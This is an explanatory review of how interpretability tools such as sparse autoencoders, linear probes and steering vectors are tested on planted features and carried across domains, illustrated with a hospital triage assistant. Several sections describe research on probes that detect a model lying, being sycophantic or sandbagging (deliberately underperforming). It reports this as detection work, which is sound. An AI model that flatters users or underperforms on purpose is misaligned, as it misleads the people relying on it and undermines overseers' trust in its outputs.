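When editing a danger latent changes nothing, it is hard to tell why, partly because nobody has a list of a large model's true features. Researchers therefore often test their methods first on systems whose features they know, where a wrong answer is evidence against the method.

In some of these systems, researchers plant the features in a toy network or in artificial activations. In others, they give a real language model prompts built from a template, so they know every variable the task depends on. They can also use scientific simulators, which generate realistic data and record the ground truth for each example.

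### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations by adding about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, and looked for the latent closest to each feature direction. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features.

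Real features vary a lot in how often they occur. When the planted features also varied in frequency, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE trained on activations from triage notes could therefore reconstruct them well and still have no latent for a rare emergency.

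These conditions make the features hard to separate, because each of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers that cosine to about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They also made features correlated and arranged many of them in hierarchies where one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

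Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored how well each latent detected its closest planted feature. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present with the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent activates. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so some latents could be expected to mix features, but they argue that SAEs for real models also have too few latents. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the planted features poorly.

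Researchers can also use planted features to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs, all trained on the same synthetic features, with three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" built from the true directions and activations. A benchmark that doesn't rank the oracle above the damaged SAEs can't be measuring how well an SAE recovers the features.

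The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. On a causal-editing benchmark, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, while SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.73. That constraint still leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point. Keeping the directions completely random lowered the score to 0.57–0.62, a smaller drop than one might hope.

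### A perfect match that is never active

A latent can also point in exactly the right direction and still fail to respond to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrates this in a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into eight numbers and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each input stands for one feature and is zero 95% of the time. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training penalised errors on some features more than on others, and the network learned to represent 22 of the 32 features and drop the rest.

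Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on h and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. A feature counted as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. Bal calls the share of features recovered "recovery precision", although most researchers would call it recall. An SAE with four active latents per input scored 1.00 on all three training seeds, while one with 13 averaged 0.11.

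To ablate a matched latent, Bal ran inputs on which only feature i was present, set the latent to zero, decoded the result and passed it through the network's own output stage. The specificity is

(fall in output i) / (average absolute change in the other outputs)

A value near 1 means the edit affects the target no more than it affects other outputs. For steering, Bal used inputs without the feature, set the latent to a fixed value and measured the rise in output i in the same way. Both scores compare an edit's effect on the target with its effect on other outputs, not with the effect of a matched control edit.

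In the SAE with perfect recovery, the median ablation specificity was 168.8, but two of the 22 matched latents scored exactly zero despite cosines above 0.9999. Neither was active on any of the 500 samples that contained its feature, so ablating them had no effect.

When Bal repeated the experiment, the perfect SAE again had two inert matches, and the network's weights explained both. For example, features 1 and 8 had nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998, and the SAE had learned one latent for both. Since its encoder cannot output negative values, the latent was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Because the matching ignored sign, the latent still counted as a near-perfect match for each. If the triage assistant stored "stable" and "in danger" in opposite directions, a latent for "stable" could count as a match for "in danger" while staying at zero on every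 note about a patient in danger.

Forcing that latent to a negative value raised output 8 with a specificity of 310. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for steering it. The encoder never produces negative values, so the edit was outside the latent's natural range and is evidence only of control. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have excluded both inert matches from the start.

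The repeat used settings that make the calculation deterministic. Training ended at different weights, and many of the figures changed.

| | 4 active latents, first run | 4 active latents, re-run | 13 active latents, first run | 13 active latents, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 100% | 100% | 11% | 82% |
| Inert latents | 2 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 133.8 | 0 | 68.3 |
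| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 37.7 | 21.4 | 16.9 |

The number of inert latents fell from 17 to 3 partly because Bal changed which latents were counted. The first run included all 22 best matches, however poor, while the re-run included only those above the 0.90 bar. Only one of the original 17 had passed that bar, so the abstract's claim that up to 77% of features passing it were inert is wrong. The number also fell because the second SAE was a much better dictionary. On a Windows computer, rounding differences changed the second SAE's count to 4 of 19. The toy network therefore shows that a perfect match can be inert, but it doesn't give a stable rate.

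Bal also ran the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts matched a latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents was never active on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Random starting weights can change which features an SAE finds in a real model too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and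 two with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine Pythia seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so a latent that other SAEs lack is not necessarily noise.

A latent might fail to reappear in a new SAE because its direction is missing, or because the new SAE has divided the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, planted features to test whether the second explanation could account for the failures. They placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds nearly always found the same 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well, so each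 SAE learned a different set.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 look similar. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer and checked how often each latent had a counterpart in the other 95. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Together, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space from seed to seed. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove every unstable latent arises in this way.

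Removing unstable latents also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text, which could hide a latent's importance in a rare emergency, because unstable latents were active at only 0.18% of positions, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Checking stability did reveal one failure that automatic labelling can miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although descriptions of the latents could still score well. A hospital could retrain its SAE with several seeds and check whether the danger latent returns, though a latent that returns may still be mislabelled. If it doesn't return, the researchers could test the small set of directions around it as one feature.

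### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

When an SAE latent fails an editing test, it helps to know whether any feature at that location would have passed. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) provided this comparison for the task in which GPT-2 Small must name the recipient, such as Mary when John gave her something. They generated the sentences, so they knew the recipient's name, the giver's name and which came first.

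They gave each value of each variable its own direction, computed as the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average on all prompts. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they edited the activation a as follows:

a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

The reference run used activations from a prompt in which Anna actually was the recipient. The supervised edits matched its prediction more than 80% of the time. Exchanging a single feature can therefore produce a good edit, so the model doesn't explain why an SAE would need to exchange many more.

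The SAEs did worse. To make the comparison fair, Makelov and colleagues let an algorithm choose which latents to exchange on each prompt, regardless of how the latents were labeled. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the recipient, with exchanges of up to six latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more exchanges to have a measurable effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed. The researchers did not tune the SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

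They also found one way an SAE can miss an important feature. In one attention head, ablating either the giver's name or the recipient's name had about the same effect on the output. Yet over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many latents for recipients and few for givers. The recipient directions were slightly longer, and when the team shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for givers. A clinical SAE could miss a danger feature in the same way, because another feature, such as the type of complaint, is slightly stronger.

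A template determines what is in the prompt, but not which of that information the network uses. Makelov and colleagues relied on an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 performs this task, and before judging any SAE they checked their three variables by editing them. Researchers would need to do the same preparation for "danger" in a clinical model.

### Physical concepts in a neutrino telescope

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) applied the full sequence of tests to PolarBERT, a transformer trained on realistic data. PolarBERT processes events from IceCube, a neutrino telescope made of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. It compresses the light pulses from each event into 256 numbers, which a final component, the direction head, uses to estimate where the neutrino came from. The events were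 simulated, so the true direction was known.

The team trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these 256 numbers and used separate events for finding candidates, validating them and testing their effects. The first test, association, required a main candidate to have an AUROC of at least 0.75. For the second, selectivity, the team matched events with and without the concept on total charge (a measure of brightness), pulse counts and true direction, then recalculated the AUROC. "Clean" events contained almost no pulses of a noise-prone type, and "noisy" events contained mostly such pulses.

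| Latent | Proposed concept | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean, bright event | 0.913 | 0.818 | Kept |
| 1006 | Clean event | 0.698 | 0.699 | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | Clean event | 0.631 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | Clean event | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 973 | Clean event | 0.561 | 0.561 | Not validated |
| 195 | Noisy event | 0.832 | 0.827 | Kept |
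| 261 | Noisy event | 0.661 | 0.642 | Rejected |

Six other latents on the two shortlists also failed, which left three from the final layer. Latents 640 and 195 did about equally well on new events, with AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.840. Across four training seeds, a counterpart of 640 passed every matching test in three of them, but a counterpart of 195 passed only in the original SAE. The test of 195 was also incomplete because the team could not match clean and noisy events on the number of reliable pulses. That number almost determined which group an event belonged to.

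The third test was for causal relevance. Replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the estimated direction by 56.4°. Removing latent 640 raised the error by only 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for removing latents that were active about as often. Removing latent 195, or copying values of these two latents between clean and noisy events, also had no more effect than the controls. Other latents could have carried the same information, so the team removed 194 latents that tended to be more active on cleaner events, which changed the error by −0.02°. In one of the three other SAEs, the same kind of removal changed the output by about 10°, but the removed group included a latent that was generally important for reconstruction.

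Latent 973 mattered much more, although it had not passed as a detector of anything, so editing only the validated latents would have missed its effect. Removing it, or moving it far enough in either direction from its natural value, raised the error by 11° to 15° on clean events. The direction head seems to depend on this latent being near its usual value, but not to use it as a measure of brightness.

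Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second component on the same 256 numbers to predict how wrong the direction estimate would be. Removing latent 640 raised the predicted error by a factor of about 1.36, far more than the controls did, and the effect had the same sign in all four SAEs. Removing latent 195 lowered the predicted error, but the effect passed the team's threshold in only one of three SAEs. The team expected the error predictor to use event quality, so this serves as a positive control and makes the null results for the direction head more credible. The effect of a feature can also depend on the output, so a claim that the model uses a feature is incomplete unless it specifies which one. For example, a danger feature might have no effect on the triage assistant's urgency level but a large effect on the tests it recommends.

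Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest error according to the error predictor reduced the median true error from 51.3° to 3.2°, while keeping the 20% with the most charge reduced it only to 20.2°. Latent 640 alone could not select the best 20% because it was active on only about 14% of events and could not rank the rest.

Here the simulator mainly supplied outcome labels, the true direction of every neutrino, which were needed to train and score the error predictor. The "clean" and "noisy" labels came from detector measurements that a real telescope also records. Hospitals have no equivalent record of outcomes for most patients, although they can use labelled data to practise working without the answers.

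### From planted features to large models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature is a separate direction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is much weaker evidence that an SAE will work on real data. In Bal's network, the features are independent, usually absent and perfectly linear. In triage notes, signs of danger may be common, they are correlated with age and ambulance arrival, and the network may not represent them along one direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so even an elaborate synthetic test could be too easy.

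A failure on a planted system is a strong warning about real models only if the planted system is easier in the respect that caused the failure, which isn't always true. The 100-dimensional test packs its features closer together than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think is realistic. Fitting 32 features into eight dimensions probably also makes opposite pairs more common than they would be in a model with thousands of dimensions. Such failures prove that a kind of error is possible, but people have to measure its frequency in the model they intend to use. Inert latents are easy to check for by running the encoder on notes that contain the concept and counting how often the latent is active.

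The neutrino study is closer to the clinical case because its concepts are correlated and were learned in training rather than being put there by the researchers. However, its null result was easier to establish because the design is unusually simple, with a direction head that receives only the 256 numbers the team edited. In a language model, later layers can also get information about danger from other words in the note, so the same result would be much harder to establish.

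## When does a feature found in one domain still work in another?

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose and tested their latents on events from the same simulated telescope. A hospital usually needs a feature that also works in a different setting. Suppose a city hospital finds a danger feature in its labeled notes, and a rural hospital with the same triage assistant wants to rely on that feature without collecting its own labels. The city notes are the source setting and the rural notes are the target.

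Three properties of the feature could carry over, each with or without the others. The feature could still rank patients in danger above safe ones. Its values could stay on the same scale, so the city hospital's alarm threshold would still give the same share of false alarms. Editing the feature could still change the assistant's output in the same way.

### Reading truth in new domains

Truthfulness is convenient for testing whether ranking carries over to another domain, because researchers can write labelled statements about almost anything. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five kinds of statements and built two datasets of lies for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*.

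| Dataset | Counts as true or honest | Counts as false or a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |
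| Sycophantic lying | The model repeats its earlier answer, which the user also prefers | The model drops its earlier answer for the one the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after an instruction to play a dishonest person | A true statement, after the same instruction |

To build the sycophancy dataset, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions, first on their own and then with a biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. The model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair, so a probe can't tell the halves apart just by detecting agreement.

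For each dataset, Ying and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. These probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets.

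In the other direction, the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. That is well below chance, so the probe tends to rank statements backwards, and flipping its sign would give about 0.72. This is probably because the label means something different in that dataset, where a true statement counts as the lie. A danger feature could fail in the same way if one hospital marks patients "urgent" when they might deteriorate and the other does so when they have waited too long.

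### What a probe for every domain shows

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist, but that a probe trained on one domain can miss them. They describe a spectrum from directions that work in every domain to directions that work in only one.

The joint probe was trained on labels from every domain, so its scores don't show that it would work in a new one. It can also score well without finding any signal that the domains share. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for true and (−1, 0) for false in domain A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B. A probe along (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly in A but not at all in B. A probe along (1, 1) separates them perfectly in both, even though the domains share no signal. Ying and colleagues suggest that their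 general directions may be mixtures of domain-specific ones.

Their erasure experiments are better evidence that some domains share part of their signal. The team removed the information that lets a linear probe tell true from false in one domain, then trained new probes on what was left. Probes for the other domains still worked in their own domain, and still transferred to some domains but no longer to others. Neither a single truth direction nor a fully separate direction for each domain would produce that pattern. When they fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, the largest subspaces were shared by three to six domains.

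How well a probe transfers can also change when a developer updates the model. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, before training as chat assistants. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. If the vendor retrains the triage assistant, the rural hospital can't assume last year's transfer result still holds.

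### Comparing directions with the Mahalanobis cosine

It would be useful to predict transfer from the directions alone. The obvious measure is the cosine between the source probe and a probe trained in the target setting, but it gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine instead:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

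Here u and v are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. Suppose u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Their ordinary cosine is 0.60. If the two entries of the activation vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, then

- uᵀΣv = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4
- √(uᵀΣu) = √4 = 2
- √(vᵀΣv) = √(4 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64) = √1.6 ≈ 1.265

The Mahalanobis cosine is 2.4 / (2 × 1.265), or about 0.95. The directions differ mainly in the second entry, where the data hardly vary, so the two probes rank city notes in nearly the same order. If the variances are swapped for rural notes, the cosine for the same pair falls to 0.18, so directions that are almost interchangeable on city notes can be nearly unrelated on rural ones.

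Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The target probe is almost perfect in its own domain, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as agreeing with the labels.

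Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why the relation is so close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between the source probe's average scores for the two classes in the target data, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the scores within each class follow a bell curve, the classes are equally common, and the target probe separates them very well, then

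AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1 the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and with s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. Both curves flatten as s grows, so the relationship between them is almost linear, with AUROC close to 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine over most of the range. In tests on three models and 24 datasets, R² stayed above 0.93, but for the ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06.

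The fit was worse when the target probe was a difference of averages (R² = 0.79) and in simulations where the rarer class made up between 0.4% and half of the examples (R² = 0.84). The second result matters for triage because few patients are in danger.

The measure can explain why a probe transferred, but it can't predict transfer to a setting without labels. The covariance matrix needs only unlabelled notes, but training the target probe requires target labels, and a hospital with those labels could compute the AUROC directly. The follow-up paper suggests finding the target direction with an unsupervised method instead, but leaves this to future work.

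### Choosing components that transfer

If a probe fails in a new domain because it relies on cues peculiar to its training data, it might do better when given only part of the activation. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-played deception and evaluated them on two datasets from an insider-trading scenario and one of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

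They first split the source activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. Then they searched for a small set of components on which a probe would transfer well. They used target labels to choose the components, but only source labels to fit the probe's weights. The probe needed 8 to 15 components on average.

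The team also tried to find good components without target labels. A language model read the source examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to generalise. This method selected 19 components.

| What the source-trained probe could use | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
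| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Share of the gap closed by descriptions | 78% | 25% |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Simpler ways of choosing components did worse. The components with the largest weights in the source probe transferred no better than the whole activation, which is consistent with that probe relying on source-specific cues.

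Choosing components from their descriptions raised one score to a useful level but left the other not far above chance, and a hospital with only source labels could not tell which result it had gotten. The study covers only one model and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not edit the components to check that they represent the contrast in their descriptions.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) chose components without using the source dataset. The researchers had Llama models answer questions in the role of honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and did the same for sycophancy. They averaged the activations for each role, found the three main directions of variation between roles, and trained probes on the activations' coordinates along those directions. This improved many transfers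 between datasets, particularly where ordinary probes had done badly, but some probes got worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so individual sycophancy results are noisy.

The best feature in the source setting may therefore not be the best one to use elsewhere. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *From Signals to Transfer*, which compared 19 kinds of input for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Raw activations and attention patterns did best within a dataset, but much of their lead disappeared on other question formats, where some more compressed inputs held up better. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. If a team picks its danger probe only by its accuracy on city notes, it is partly selecting for patterns peculiar to the city hospital.

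### Good transfer with the wrong name

A probe can also transfer well because both settings share a cue other than the concept. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Across 20 regulatory domains, directions computed within each domain had an average AUROC of 0.952, and directions taken from other domains scored 0.943.

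Deleting the rule from the text, or replacing it with a rule from another domain, barely changed the scores. Despite the apparently excellent transfer, the direction was responding to something about the scenario, perhaps that it sounded like a violation, and not to whether the scenario broke the rule. A danger feature that responds to alarming vocabulary could transfer between hospitals just as well.

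Performance dropped as the target became less like the source. When Sadhu and colleagues pooled eleven datasets on regulation and safety and held out one at a time, the average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for directions computed on the target dataset. A simple classifier based on word counts also averaged 0.728. Scores were close to chance when they held out all of the safety datasets (0.55) or all of the regulatory ones (0.48).

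They also found that chance performance can be above 0.5. A random direction averaged 0.71 on the regulatory task when they picked the best of 17 layers for it on validation data. A transfer score should be compared with the score of a random direction given the same choice of layers.

### Moving the alarm threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if all the scores are shifted or rescaled together. Suppose danger values in the city average 2 on safe notes and 5 on notes about endangered patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 3.64 then gives false alarms on 5% of safe notes. Now suppose every value is 1 higher in the rural hospital, perhaps because the notes follow a different template. The AUROC is 0.98 in both places, but the old threshold gives false alarms on 26% of the rural hospital's safe notes.

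A detector's false-alarm rate can rise sharply when the prompts change. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes a detector for unsafe prompts whose threshold gave 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts. On the safe prompts in another test set, XSTest, the same procedure gave 31% false alarms for a transferred direction and 27% for a native one. Since the native direction did almost as badly, most of the problem came from the change in prompts rather than from the transfer. The transferred direction still ranked prompts well. With new thresholds, it could catch 50% to 90% of unsafe prompts at false-alarm rates of 0.2% to 9.8%.

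Sadhu and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a threshold fixed across datasets produced false-alarm rates of 77% to 94% at a setting meant to catch 95% of violations. They also report that Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, ranked the regulatory cases well (AUROC 0.908) but had an F1 score of only 0.158 at its built-in threshold. Resetting the threshold with only ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.766.

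The rural hospital could set a threshold without labels by flagging the top 5% of all its notes. If 2% of its patients are in danger, at most 5.1% of safe notes would set off the alarm. That controls the number of alarms, but the hospital still wouldn't know how many endangered patients the alarm misses.

### Reading well and steering badly

Ying and colleagues also tested whether directions that read truth in many domains can steer a model towards it. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. After adding a direction, they measured the change in

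log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, which reduces the odds by about 7%. It raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong one more.

These effects are small, mostly changes in the model's confidence that didn't flip its answers. The comparison also favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and the test questions were factual. The general direction included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one. The experiment shows that a direction can predict truth well across domains and still steer badly in one of them. Showing that narrow directions steer better in general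 would require testing each direction on questions from every domain.

How well an edit carries over may depend more on the dataset where it is applied than on the one where it was found. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in the prompt, and found that their effect depended mainly on the dataset they were applied to. Vectors trained on any of the datasets worked on the science questions in GPQA. Vectors that pointed in similar directions did not reliably have similar effects. One vector for Gemma-3 12B worked on other datasets even though it didn't point in the same direction as the vectors trained on them. Vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B pointed in moderately similar directions but mostly had no effect.

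*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that transfer depends on how natural the steered trait is in the target task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that steering can help on average while pushing some inputs the wrong way, and that it often weakens when the prompt changes. If an edit fails on rural notes, the feature may be as good as before, and the output may just be harder to change there.

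### Which mechanisms have to stay the same

Medical researchers face a similar question when they want to apply the results of a trial in one city to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability. They ask when experiments in one population, combined with only observational data from a second, can give the causal effect in the second. The answer depends on which mechanisms differ between the two populations. They draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations.

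In their simplest example, a treatment works differently at different ages, and the two cities have different age distributions. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the star marks the target city. The formula weights the effects from the trial by the target city's age distribution.

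The same calculation applies to an edit. Suppose raising the danger feature corrects 40% of missed cases with long notes and 10% of those with short notes. In the city, 80% of missed cases have long notes, so the edit corrects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% overall. If only 30% of the rural hospital's missed cases have long notes, the formula gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%.

This is wrong if note length only stands in for something else. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, language skill stands in for age. If people in the second city learn the language younger, two people with the same skill may differ in age, and so in how they respond to treatment. Similarly, the edit may work on long city notes because they usually contain vital signs. If rural notes get long because nurses paste in medication lists, the 40% no longer applies. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the nurses write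 their notes, as well as how long the notes are.

The groups also shouldn't depend on anything the edit changes. If researchers group notes by the assistant's summary, and the edit changes that summary, they have to base the weights on how common each kind of summary is after the edit.

One advantage of a language model over a clinical trial is that part of the mechanism can be exactly the same in both places. If both hospitals use the same weights and instructions, identical notes go through identical computations. The edit's average effect on the urgency level can then differ between the hospitals only if their mix of notes differs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can measure that effect directly by rerunning the edit on rural notes, without any labels.

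Ranking depends on how a patient's condition leads to the words in the note. This mechanism is outside the model, so it can differ between hospitals even when the assistant is identical. Whether an edited urgency level is better for the patient also depends on how patients fare under each hospital's care. For both questions, the rural hospital needs either labels or a good reason to think the relevant mechanism is the same as in the city.

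Joshi and colleagues argue that unexamined assumptions of this kind explain why edits to a model's stored knowledge often fail outside the prompts used to test them. They leave open whether the criteria for transportability could predict, before an edit, which prompts the edit should work on.

Sometimes an effect can't be transported, or there are no target data to put into the formula. For these cases, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, calculate a range for the effect. The user states how far the target's mechanisms might differ from the source's, and the range covers every target within that limit. In a much simpler version of the idea, suppose the edit's effects on long and short notes could each be up to 5 points higher or lower in the rural hospital. The estimate of 19% then becomes a range of 14% to 24%. Felekis and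 colleagues derived their practical bounds for linear models and tested them on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, so applying them to a language model would take further work. The range is also only as reliable as the limit the user chooses, and a hospital without target labels would have to justify 5 points from what it knows about its patients and nurses.

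## How well do features carry over between medical datasets?

A hospital without labels can't measure how much worse a feature performs on its own notes. Researchers can measure comparable losses using medical questions with answer keys in both the source and target settings. Two studies from 2026 do this with probes that detect whether an answer is right or wrong, rather than whether a patient is in danger. Neither study edits the model, so both measure only how well the probes' rankings carry over.

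### Changing one thing at a time

Medical datasets usually differ in wording, topics and how examiners wrote the wrong answers. When a probe does worse on a new dataset, the drop alone doesn't show which difference caused it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) therefore varied writing style, specialty and exam separately in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*.

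The study used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, with instructions to keep the wrong answers wrong. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then received each question with one of its answers, followed by a request to say whether the answer was medically correct. A linear probe on the activation at the end of that request predicted whether the answer was right.

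The team trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. Since the medical content of the test questions stayed the same, any change in the score should come from the rewriting.

| Style | Example | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 |
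| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 |

The average loss on the three unfamiliar styles was just under 0.10. A smaller set of rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash gave a similar loss of 0.079. The clinical notes did worst in all four models, which is a concern for triage because arrival notes look a lot like them. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the unfamiliar ones, with a loss of at most 0.033 on textbook questions.

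These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style using the test labels. When they chose one layer per model using only textbook questions, the loss rose to 0.160. A hospital with labels only from the source setting would have to choose its layer this way.

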